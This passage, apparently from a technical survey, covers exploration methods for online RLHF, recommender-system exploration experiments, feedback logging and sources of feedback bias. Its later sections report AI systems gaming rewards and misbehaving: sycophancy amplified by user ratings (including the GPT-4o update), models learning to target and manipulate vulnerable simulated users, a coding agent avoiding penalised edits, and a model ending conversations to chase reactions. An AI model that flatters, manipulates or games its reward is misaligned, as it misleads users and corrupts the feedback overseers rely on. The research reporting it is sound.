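Xie and colleagues proposed a bonus that requires no ensemble. Their algorithm, XPO, takes one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. It then chooses the policy that minimises

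DPO loss + α × sum of log π(y′)

Here y′ is the reference policy's response in each past pair, and α sets the strength of the bonus. The added term is lower when the policy gives less probability to y′, so it favours policies that write other responses.

In the two-response example, online DPO fails because its loss is the same for the reference policy and the best policy. XPO fixes this by adding a term that favours the policy that writes the better response, so the next pair compares the two responses.

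Xie and colleagues proved that XPO's shortfall from the best policy after T comparisons is at most of order √(C/T), apart from logarithmic factors and factors for the range of the rewards and policies. C is the coverability, at most 2 in this example. The bound contains no exponential in 1/β, but it grows as e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 7 when R is 1 point and 330 when R is 2.9 points.

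The theorem assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum, which Xie and colleagues expect to become harder as β falls. If the policy has a separate logit for each response and training moves in small steps, the bonus in the two-response example pushes towards the better response in proportion to its current probability, which is one in 518 at β = 0.02. Some of the work of finding a rare response therefore shifts from raters to computation.

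With lock-in, the push can even go the wrong way. On average, a small step on XPO's added term changes each response's logit in proportion to

π(y) − π₀(y)

where π₀ is the reference policy. The locked-in policy writes far fewer stories than the reference policy, so the bonus makes stories rarer still. XPO would nevertheless recover here, because half of its responses come from the reference policy, which still supplies stories to compare. The theorem also makes α shrink as 1/√T, so this evidence eventually outweighs the bonus.

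Xie and colleagues trained a Llama model of eight billion parameters with three rounds of XPO. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.4 per cent, compared with 27.3 per cent for a model trained the same way without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the rates were 27.2 and 24.9 per cent. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move these results by 3 to 4 points, so the gains could be due to chance.

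Li and colleagues generalised the approach. They had shown that one common bonus leaves the policy unchanged under a KL penalty, and they asked what a working bonus must do. Their condition is that it should push a response's probability up more strongly the less often past policies have sampled that response. In practice, they let the reference policy stand in for the past policies. Under the usual KL penalty, their general exploratory bonus gives the objective

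DPO loss − α × average of g(π(y)) over the reference policy's responses

where g(π) can be −π, 1/π or arctanh(1 − π). XPO's term corresponds to g(π) = −log π. Li and colleagues proved that their bonuses satisfy the condition, but the theorem doesn't bound regret.

Using the reference policy as a stand-in causes the same problem with the abandoned story. Applied as written, the versions with 1/π and arctanh(1 − π) make stories rarer. The version with −π favours stories, but only in proportion to how often they now appear. All three count a response as well explored if the reference policy wrote it often, even when raters have seen it only four times.

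With two base models, the three versions beat the original model 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points more often than DPO did. A more relevant test used about 12,000 mathematics problems that a model had failed to solve in two attempts, so correct answers were likely to be rare. An automatic checker supplied the preferences. After training with the bonus, the model solved an average of 62 to 63 per cent of problems within 16 attempts across three benchmarks, compared with 57 per cent after DPO. This suggests the bonus can help when good responses are uncommon, although a checker, unlike a learned reward model, can't become locked in.

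### A bonus based on the comparisons already made

The record of past comparisons is a more direct guide to what remains unexplored. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, represent each response by a list of numbers taken from the language model. For each pair, they subtract one list from the other to get a vector ψ. They then compute

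M = λI + sum of ψψᵀ over past pairs

b = c × √(ψᵀM⁻¹ψ)

where I is the identity matrix, λ is a small positive number and c sets the scale. The value b estimates how far the reward gap for a new pair could be from its current estimate. If all past comparisons varied along a single direction, with ψ of length 1 and λ = 1, b would fall from c with no comparisons to c/2 after three and c/10 after 99.

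Training maximises the DPO log-likelihood plus α times the average of

σ(estimated reward gap + b)

which is an optimistic estimate of the probability that the policy's response beats the one it is compared with. The story would keep a large bonus under this formula if few past comparisons resembled story against list, however often the reference policy writes stories.

Zhang and colleagues proved that regret, measured in lost win probability, grows at most as d√T, where d is the number of features. The bound also contains a factor exponential in the size of the reward model's weights, and it assumes that reward is a linear function of known features. They give a second bound, of order √(dT/γ) plus a term that doesn't grow with T, for cases where every round's comparisons cover all directions by at least γ. But they also assume that ψ has length at most 1, so γ can't exceed 1/d and the second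 bound is no better than the first.

After three rounds, the method scored 41.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for DPO. It solved 62.5 per cent of easy programming problems at the first attempt, compared with 57.6 per cent for DPO, and 9.7 per cent of hard ones, compared with 8.7 per cent for DPO. Its comparisons were also spread more evenly over the feature space.

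The trained version explores less than the formula would. To avoid extra sampling, it computes the bonus only on logged responses, so a response absent from the log gets no bonus. By default, it also draws both responses from the current policy, because taking one from the reference policy gave a lower reward. This removes the fixed source of stories that would keep XPO from failing.

### Changing what new responses are compared with

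A bonus is useful only if the resulting comparisons reduce the uncertainty that earned it. Li and Yan had shown that a fixed comparison policy can prevent this, either because the decisive response never appears or because the comparison response is too poor to separate two good ones. Their algorithm therefore compares one response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. It chooses the reward estimate that maximises

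log-likelihood of the choices + α × largest possible improvement over the current policy

The improvement is the gain in average estimated reward minus the KL penalty, maximised over all policies.

In the paper's example with three responses, only A is good, but the current policy writes B and C. Raising A's score gives the largest predicted improvement over this policy, and raters' choices so far don't contradict a higher score. The next policy therefore writes A, and raters compare it with B or C from the previous policy.

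Li and Yan proved that regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)) and depends only polynomially on the number of responses and the range of rewards. The exponent is about 0.505 at β = 0.02 and 0.67 at β = 1. If the reference policy produces a much-preferred response up to κ times less often than a worse one, the bound grows by a factor of κ^β. For κ = 268,000 and β = 0.02, that factor is only 1.3, whereas passive sampling would need well over 100,000 pairs.

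However, the algorithm needs a separate score for every possible response, and the bound grows at least as fast as the square of their number. The result is strong for three responses but is not very informative for a language model, which can write a vast number of them. The main theorem does not include prompts, and the paper reports no experiments.

Nan and colleagues search for an informative opponent instead, in a setting where preferences need not follow a single reward function. Their exploratory Nash method, ENPO, first fits a new policy, with an added term that keeps it close to the previous one. It then looks for an alternative policy that agrees with the new policy on past comparisons but differs from it elsewhere. If D(y) is the logarithm of the new policy's probability for y divided by the alternative's, ENPO chooses an explorer policy and an alternative that together maximise

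(average D on recent responses − average D on the explorer's responses)² / (λ + past disagreement)

Past disagreement is the squared difference in D between the two responses in a pair, averaged within each earlier round and summed over those rounds. Suppose the difference in the numerator is 5 and λ = 1. The ratio is 25 if past disagreement is 0, meaning past comparisons can't distinguish the two policies at all, but only 0.25 if past disagreement is 99. In the next round, raters compare responses from the explorer and some from an earlier policy with fresh responses from the policy just fitted.

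ENPO's regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and depends polynomially rather than exponentially on 1/β. In the proof, the number of comparisons in round t grows as t³, reaching around a million by round 100.

For experiments, Nan and colleagues replaced the search with an approximation that needs less compute. In its best setting, this version scored 58.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 53.7 for the best setting of INPO, the passive method it builds on, and 47.1 for XPO. But at INPO's best step size, the exploratory method scored slightly lower than INPO, at 52.0 per cent. Its advantage came from staying stable at steps eight times as large, where INPO fell to 30.2. The term that keeps successive policies close could account for much of this stability, so the gain isn't clear evidence that the method found responses INPO had missed.

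### Rare candidates and misleading uncertainty

Directed selection can pick a neglected response only if the policy generates it. If a response has a small probability p on each draw, it appears in a random pair with probability about 2p and among sixteen candidates with probability about 16p. Even a perfect selection rule therefore shows it to raters at most eight times as often as random choice does. Over 200,000 prompts, raters would see the locked-in story about six times instead of less than once. Restricting sampling to the five most probable tokens could reduce both numbers to zero.

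Bonuses can go further because they change the policy, but they still work through responses that the policy gives some probability. Nan and colleagues limit their theory to policies that can produce exactly the same set of responses as the reference policy.

Uncertainty estimates can also be wrong where data are missing. For the story, 100 reward heads with the appropriate spread would predict preferences with a variance of about 0.04. If they all generalised alike from other prompts and their estimated gaps differed by only about 0.1, the variance would be 0.0004, and two differently worded lists could easily look more informative. This is a particular concern when the heads share one underlying model, because they can agree on the wrong score if its representation omits what makes a story good. Features taken from the language model, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues, have the same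 weakness.

A little undirected randomness could supply the missing candidates. If one of the sixteen responses came from the reference policy, about 100 of every 1,000 prompts about the sky would have a story among their candidates. Those stories could go to raters until the ensemble's predictions about them agreed. Asghari and colleagues drew all sixteen responses from the current policy, so their experiment doesn't test this combination.

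## Randomised outputs in live systems

Recommender systems have run a similar loop on real users for much longer than chat assistants have. A video service shows what its model ranks highest, records what people watch, and retrains the model on those records, so a video that the model underrates is rarely shown and produces little data that could correct its ranking. Several services have tested exploration on live traffic, and most used directed methods rather than undirected noise. Exploration is easier for these services than for language models because a service can show any item in its catalogue, whereas a language model first has to write the response.

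### What recommenders gained from exploring

Early work used simulations. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users who each consumed one item per round while new items kept arriving. Training the recommender only once made users' choices slightly more alike for a while, but their similarity then returned to the level that ideal recommendations would produce. Except when recommendations were random, retraining every round on the data the recommender had shaped made choices more alike than ideal recommendations required, and users gained nothing from the extra similarity.

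Recommendations can also change users' interests. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user whose interest in an item rose or fell each time it appeared, depending on whether the user clicked. With a fixed pool of 100 items, interests drifted towards extremes under every recommendation rule, though most slowly under random recommendations. For a system that knew the user's interests exactly, a little noise sped up the drift by showing items whose appeal was growing fastest, while larger amounts slowed it. If people's preferences for responses drift in this way, injected randomness may help a reward model track the drift, but it won't stop it.

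An ordinary live test can easily miss the benefit of exploration. A service gives the exploring version to some users and the usual version to others, but trains one model on data from both groups. Both groups then benefit from what the service learns through exploration, while only the exploring group gets the worse outputs that exploration can produce. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds that exploration traffic, typically 1 to 5 per cent of the total, is often too small to change the shared training data.

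Su and colleagues avoided this problem on a short-video platform with billions of users. In a test on 5 per cent of traffic, they kept separate logs from the usual greedy ranking and from a system that ranked videos by Thompson sampling. They trained a model on each log and served both models greedily, so the models differed only in their training data. The model trained on the exploratory log left users more satisfied, and its advantage grew over three months. This is the most direct live evidence that exploration improves what a model learns, although the exploration was directed.

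Su and colleagues' other experiments measured effects on the catalogue. Reserving some slots for new and rarely watched videos led about 50 per cent more of them to attract over 10,000 positive interactions within three months. In a four-week test with 5 per cent of traffic in each arm, removing random parts of the catalogue reduced the number of satisfied daily users, and the loss grew over time. In a six-week test with 0.3 per cent of traffic in each arm, Thompson sampling increased the number of satisfied daily users and raised positive interactions with new videos by 1.2 to 2.6 per cent. Su and colleagues suspect that part of this gain came from users of that platform preferring fresh videos, a preference that people asking an assistant for help may not share.

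*PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to the three parts of Pinterest that account for 92 per cent of content impressions. The changes include a bonus for items that few people have seen. To measure the value of fresh content, Pinterest shows one group of users only items created before the experiment began, and removes an equal amount of content at random for a comparison group. The gain in successful sessions from fresh content was 24 per cent larger in 2025 than in 2024 in North America, and 49 per cent larger elsewhere.

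Much of the improvement came from better predictions rather than explicit exploration. For example, the team randomly hid items' engagement histories during training, which made the model rely more on their content. On one part of the site, the simple exploration bonus raised engagement with fresh content by about 3 per cent, and a bonus based on the model's uncertainty added nearly 6 per cent more. Changes to the ranking model's features and architecture added about 6 and 9 per cent. A reward model that generalises better would need fewer random outputs to correct it.

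A small amount of exploration can be enough when the options are few. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 20-day test on Roblox, a gaming platform that uses Thompson sampling to choose the thumbnail image for each game. The test gave each new thumbnail an initial probability of either 3 or 10 per cent of beating the current best one. The new thumbnail eventually won in 71.65 per cent of cases at the lower setting and 71.73 per cent at the higher one. Losing thumbnails received 52.1 and 50.6 per cent of impressions respectively, compared with 64.1 per cent under the old practice of discarding all earlier data when a new thumbnail arrived. Roblox launched the 10 per cent version, partly because game developers could barely see a 3 per cent share on their dashboards. Every version tested included some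 exploration, so the test did not measure what would happen with none.

*Exploratory creative pre-ranking* (2026) isolates the short-term loss from randomisation. In a replay of logged advertising data, ranking ads by random draws from the system's probability distributions for their performance gave a lift of 8.14 per cent, compared with 9.51 per cent for ranking them by their estimated averages. The 1.37-point difference includes none of the benefit of exploration, because the ads chosen in a replay cannot improve later estimates.

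Users can supply variation too. *Bridging Passive and Active* (2026) describes a live product that suggests ways to start a conversation. When its developers also trained it on queries that users had typed themselves, it showed 31 per cent more distinct suggestions, and users clicked on 57 per cent more distinct ones. Similarly, users of a chat assistant can ask for a story about the sky even if the reward model gives stories low scores. Their reactions would show whether the story was good, but not whether people who asked why the sky is blue would have preferred a story.

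### Recording how likely each output was

Data from randomised outputs are more useful if the system also records each output's propensity, the probability with which it showed that output. *PinDCO* (2026) gives an example from Pinterest's advertising. When an ad has n versions, the system shows the highest-scoring one with probability 1 − ε and each of the others with probability ε/(n − 1). With six versions and ε = 5 per cent, each lower-scoring version has a propensity of 1 per cent.

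Inverse-propensity weighting divides each observation by its propensity, so an output shown 1 per cent of the time counts 100-fold. Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 questions about the sky, half from children and half from adults. It tells a story to half of the children, who like it 90 per cent of the time, and to 1 per cent of the adults, who like it 20 per cent of the time. The developers want to know how many people would like the answer if everyone got a story:

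| | Stories shown | Liked | Weight | Weighted likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 2,500 | 2,250 | 2 | 4,500 |
| Adults | 50 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total | 2,550 | 2,260 | | 5,500 |

In the unweighted data, 89 per cent of people appear to like stories, because most of the stories went to children. Weighting gives the correct figure, 55 per cent (5,500 out of 10,000).

The drawback is a noisier estimate. If five more of the 50 adults had liked their story, the estimate would have risen from 55 to 60 per cent. Its standard error is about 3 percentage points, roughly nine times what it would be if all 10,000 people had received stories.

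Weighting can't help if the propensity is zero. If no adult ever received a story, the log would be the same, and the weighted total would be 4,500 likes, whether adults liked stories 20 or 90 per cent of the time. Developers can collect new data by showing stories to adults later, but that doesn't repair the old log. They can also assume that adults resemble children, but they can't check this against the log. Gudmundsson and colleagues found a practical version of this problem at Pinterest. When the system severely underrated fresh items, giving extra weight to the few existing records was not enough, and the system had to show those items more often.

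For a language model, the propensity of an exact text is usually too small to use. If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. It is easier to randomise which policy responds. If the system sends a random 1 per cent of requests to the reference policy, that choice has a propensity of 0.01 whatever text the policy produces. Weighting users' reactions to those responses by 100 gives an estimate of how users would react if the reference policy answered every request.

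Comparisons need these weights only when the reward model can't represent people's preferences, or when developers want to use old logs to predict how people would respond to a different policy. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make repeatedly retrained recommenders more useful and users' choices less alike. They advise developers to at least log information about the deployed system alongside users' behaviour.

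### How deployed assistants collect feedback

For the original ChatGPT, OpenAI sampled several completions of randomly selected messages and had trainers rank them. Applications now often ask users to choose between two responses. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, some developers may train later models on these choices, while others use them only to evaluate models.

Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its site for trying out and building with its models, describes ratings of responses and occasional choices between responses shown side by side. When someone votes, Google records all the responses shown, the model that generated them, and its parameter settings. With a copy of the model and the rule for picking pairs, a developer could use such records to calculate propensities, the probabilities that the system would show those responses.

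OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes small live tests, run before each release, that track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o also used the thumbs ratings as a reward signal in training.

The quickest published loops come from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its Tab model and collect the data for the next training step. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified example of the reward, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. The best policy is then to suggest an edit only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25 per cent.

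This design can lead to lock-in. If the model wrongly learns to withhold a useful kind of suggestion, programmers can't accept it, and showing nothing keeps earning a reward of 0. The published results are somewhat reassuring. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, but its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher, so the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). However, the total could stay the same even if one useful kind of suggestion was lost, provided programmers accepted more of the others.

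Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learns from users in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. In live tests, Composer's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

None of these developers reports a live test of injected randomness. The Cursor models learn from responses sampled from the policy itself. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes a three-way test at Meta with at least a million prompts in each arm, but the arms differed in how much weight training gave to predicted "love" reactions. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026), a smaller, related study, used Thompson sampling to choose how a robot spoke to people in a public place, so the robot's past rewards guided the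 randomness.

### How much traffic a correction takes

Suppose developers want to measure the reward gap between stories and the assistant's usual answers. About 400 informative comparisons give a standard error near 0.1, by the formula used earlier for pairs of responses. The system randomises 1 per cent of its traffic, and 5 per cent of the randomised responses are stories. If it shows each one beside a usual answer and every user chooses, it needs

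400 / (0.01 × 0.05) = 800,000 interactions

At Tab's rate of 400 million requests a day, that is about three minutes of traffic. An assistant with 10,000 interactions a day would need 80 days. The requirement changes greatly with the assumptions:

| Change from the basic example | Interactions needed |
|---|---|
| None | 800,000 |
| Randomise 3 per cent of traffic | 267,000 |
| Only one user in ten makes a choice | 8 million |
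| Stories are 0.1 per cent of randomised responses | 40 million |
| The error affects only 2 per cent of prompts | 40 million |
| Collect 20 comparisons instead of 400 | 40,000 |

The 20 comparisons in the last row may be enough to break lock-in. If stories are really 1 point better, these comparisons measure the gap with a standard error of about 0.5, which is usually enough to show that stories are at least as good as the alternatives. Once the reward model raises their score, the policy starts writing stories again, and ordinary comparisons can measure the gap more precisely.

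Collecting enough reactions takes far more traffic than collecting enough comparisons. At Meta, about 0.1 per cent of the assistant's messages received a "love" reaction. If stories received them at a similar rate, estimating that rate to within about 10 per cent would take 100 reactions, or about 100,000 stories. With the same 1 per cent of traffic and 5 per cent of draws, collecting that many stories would take 200 million interactions, 250 times as many as in the basic example.

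There must also be enough new data to affect training. Four hundred comparisons can have little effect when mixed with millions of older ones, especially if the reward model has learned to score stories by a feature they share with many other responses. Developers can give the randomised comparisons extra weight or sample them more often. For its model of "love" reactions, Meta increased the share of positive examples from about 0.1 per cent of messages to 10 per cent of the training data. A separate test set of randomised comparisons would show whether the extra weight or sampling had corrected the score.

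### What users bear and what they agree to

In the basic example, 8,000 of the 800,000 interactions include a randomised response. If that response replaces the usual answer, the user may get a worse one. Showing the two answers side by side lets the user keep the usual one, but gives them more to read and interrupts their work.

Complaints on OpenAI's forum illustrate this problem, though they don't show how common it is. In *Stupid Feature*, a ChatGPT user objected to having to choose between two answers that were sometimes practically identical and sometimes both wrong. In another post, *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a user complained that comparisons broke their momentum and asked for a better layout and a comment field.

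Even if random outputs do little harm on average, a random answer about a drug dose could injure someone. Developers should therefore exclude high-stakes prompts, such as those about medical treatment, legal deadlines or suicide, before making the random draw. OpenAI said in its account of the GPT-4o update that many people now use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, so these exclusions could cover a significant share of conversations.

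Excluded prompts have zero probability of receiving a randomised response, so the live data can't correct errors on them. Developers could instead show alternative responses to paid experts, who can judge them without acting on them. The log should record which prompts were excluded. Otherwise, a developer might assume the 1 per cent rate applied to every prompt and compute the wrong weights.

Allowing a company to train on a conversation is different from agreeing to receive an experimental answer. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company may train on conversations from its services for individuals unless users opt out. If a user who has opted out rates a response, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. It excludes business customers' data by default. Google describes its feedback as voluntary and warns people not to submit it on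 conversations that contain sensitive or personal information.

*Constraining Participation* (2024) argues that feedback features have made users participants in developing language models. On that view, people should know when they are taking part. A side-by-side choice makes this fairly clear, but a randomised response shown alone does not. A developer could label such responses or ask people to join an experimental group in advance. But everyone outside the group would then have a propensity of zero, so the developer couldn't learn their preferences from the data.

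Letting users turn exploration on or off would give them more control. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) tested such a switch for recommendations, with language models standing in for users. The models chose exploration in 61 to 73 per cent of cases when the system had a long history of the user's choices, but usually chose to have it off when the history was short. Because the choices were made by models, they are weak evidence of what people would choose.

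### Signs of lock-in

An assistant's usual measures may look good during lock-in because they cover only what it currently writes. At Meta, the reward model's average scores for ten versions of the assistant correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of "love" reactions in live tests. This supports using the reward model to compare those versions, but it isn't evidence of how people would have reacted to a kind of response none of them produced.

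A more direct check is to periodically compare the current policy's outputs with fresh samples from the reference policy. In the sky example, the reward model scores the story 1.1 points below the list, so it predicts that stories will win 25 per cent of comparisons. People actually choose them 73 per cent of the time. A thousand fresh reference responses would contain about 100 stories. Those stories would win about 73 of 100 comparisons with the current policy's lists instead of the predicted 25, which is far too large a difference to be chance.

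Developers have to sort these comparisons by kind of response. The other 900 reference responses are lists and should win about half of their comparisons. Overall, the reference policy would win about 52 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. Fresh samples from other models could reveal good responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Developers can start by sorting responses by broad features such as format or approach, but they can still miss a category that nobody thought to define.

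Pinterest uses a related check to find where its system loses fresh content. At each stage, its engineers measure how much of the incoming content is fresh and what share of that fresh content reaches the next stage. On one part of the site, fresh items reached the ranking stage at about the same rate as older ones, but most then ranked too low for users to see. A language-model developer could count each kind of response in the output of the reference policy and of every later policy. A sharp fall in one kind would show where to collect human comparisons, though it wouldn't prove lock-in, since the policy may have dropped a bad habit.

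Such counts can also reveal other problems. Jackson and colleagues noticed that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits. Their reward function did not penalise it for code it hadn't written, so it had learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. The edit rate stabilised after they changed the reward function. More randomness would have produced more examples of risky edits, but the faulty reward would still have favoured asking questions.

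## Errors that randomised outputs do not correct

Human feedback can be as faulty as Composer's original reward function. A consistent reward estimate converges to whatever the feedback measures, which may not be what developers want. Suppose raters compare a flattering answer with a better, candid one, and choose the flattering one 60 per cent of the time. The fitted reward gap converges to log(60/40), or about 0.4 points in favour of flattery. The estimate has a standard error of 0.2 with 100 comparisons and 0.02 with 10,000. If the reference policy writes each answer half the time, the trained policy at β = 0.1 flatters users 98 per cent of the time. Injected randomness would keep candid answers in the data, but raters would still prefer the flattering ones.

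### When raters prefer the wrong answer

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) assumed unlimited comparisons, which removes sampling error, and considered prompts in which the user holds a false belief. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, answers that agree with the user get a higher average reward than answers that correct the user exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing agreement over correction are positive.

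Because log-odds give large weight to lopsided results, the average can favour correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. If agreement wins 60 per cent of the time in nine of ten pairs, and correction wins 99 per cent of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds slightly favour correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction by instructing a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each test question. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several sampled answers made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

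Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from raising the rate of agreement above the reference policy's. In the example with a gap of 0.4 points, a penalty of 0.4 brings flattery back to half of all answers. The method requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to tell which beliefs are false. They proved that the penalty is the smallest change that is sufficient, but didn't train a model with it. They also conjecture that raters would favour agreement less if they judged answers to other people's prompts instead of their own.

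More exploration could make this kind of error worse. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training a safety-tuned Llama model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Ordinary sampling produced such responses within a few rounds, although the starting model almost never gave them. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded this encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and treated the others appropriately. A check of 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of including none of those users.

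Williams and colleagues expect better exploration to make manipulation more effective, though they didn't test this. Adding safety data to the training did little to reduce manipulation. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the update's changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift because users can favour agreeable answers.

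A live test did not catch the problem. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the offline evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. Two days of monitoring after the release, including user feedback, made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

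Showing the test users a wider range of responses would not have solved the sycophancy problem, because their approval was part of it. OpenAI decided to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when live tests look good. The episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, since the update combined several changes.

Meta's three-way live test in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* gives clearer evidence, because only the weight on predicted "love" reactions varied. The moderate weight raised the rate of these reactions by 9.7 per cent and lowered the average helpfulness score by about 4 per cent. The higher weight raised reactions by 28 per cent and lowered helpfulness by about 16 per cent. It also raised the share of responses containing "bye" from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and the model sometimes ended conversations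 for no reason. The remedy was to limit the weight on reactions and keep separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

### When only some users respond

Feedback can also mislead when every response is sincere. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 users prefer answer A and 2 per cent of them vote, while 400 prefer answer B and 6 per cent of them vote. B wins by 24 votes to 12. The same result could arise from a population that really does prefer B:

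| Who votes | Prefer A | Prefer B | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent of A's supporters, 6 per cent of B's | 600 | 400 | 12 | 24 |
| 3.6 per cent of everyone | 333 | 667 | 12 | 24 |

With a million users, the expected votes are 12,000 to 24,000, and they still don't distinguish the two populations. Randomising which answer appears first, or how often each one appears, doesn't change users' willingness to vote. Recorded propensities don't help because they don't include the chance that a user votes.

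The error matters most when the KL penalty is weak. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often and β = 0.1, a policy trained on these votes writes A about 0.1 per cent of the time, whereas a policy trained on everyone's votes would write A 98 per cent of the time.

The direction of the bias depends on the feedback signal. *WildFeedback* (2024) found that users were more likely to give feedback when they were dissatisfied. Meta's "love" reactions, by contrast, clustered in personal writing, recommendations and emotional conversations with the assistant.

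A lack of feedback is also ambiguous, because users don't always react to responses they like. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that users may copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation. If users copy 6 per cent of responses, they might like 60 per cent and copy a tenth of those, or like 12 per cent and copy half. For each response, their method estimates both the probability that a user likes it and the probability that a user who likes it will react. Its estimate of preferences is unbiased if it correctly infers why users didn't react. The method performed well in their tests, but those tests simulated which users would respond.

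Outside information about response rates can reduce the bias. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated selective ratings on a public data set, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A model given approximate figures for how often people give positive and negative ratings was off by 4 to 13 points. Similar models without those figures were off by 22 to 33 points.

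Developers could also randomise whom they ask and follow up until nearly everyone answers. If 100 randomly chosen users all answered, about 60 would choose A, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. That would be better evidence than the 36,000 votes from a million users, in which A gets only a third. If many of the chosen users didn't answer, though, the votes would be biased again.

### When the outputs change what people want

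So far we have assumed that users' preferences are fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user called Bob who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100, so his total rating is positive from the third exposure onwards. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings will therefore convert him.

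Randomising individual responses doesn't reveal whether an assistant has changed its users' preferences. Suppose new users choose a flattering answer over a candid one 50 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of the time after a month with a flattering assistant. If that assistant gives a candid answer at random 3 per cent of the time, developers can correctly measure the current preference as 70 per cent, but they can't tell that the assistant caused the increase. To find that out, they could randomly assign some users to a candid assistant for the whole month and compare them with the rest.

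In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week experiment that randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. People in the sycophantic group found their conversations more helpful than the neutral group did and felt better afterwards. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, which they rated 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70. The gap between their inclination to seek advice from the assistant and from friends and family also narrowed by 0.37 points. These effects are small and self-reported, but ratings of single conversations would have missed them and favoured the sycophantic assistant.

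Developers who measure a change still have to decide which preferences the system should serve. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that users later regret. But Carroll and colleagues showed that, under weak conditions, maximising people's satisfaction at each moment over a long enough period always creates an incentive to influence them.

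Using only people's initial preferences has the opposite problem. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories, the system would keep showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each one either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

### When the reward model is too simple

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show how much the mix of comparisons matters when the fitted model can't represent people's preferences. Their example has three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy, which DPO fits directly to the comparisons, has only one adjustable parameter, α, and the only scores it can express are approximately α for A, −α for B and 0 for C.

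With unlimited comparisons, the best value of α for three mixtures of pairs is:

| Pairs that people compare | Best α | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A with C only | 1 | A, C, B |
| A with B only | −0.5 | B, C, A |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.43 | B, C, A |

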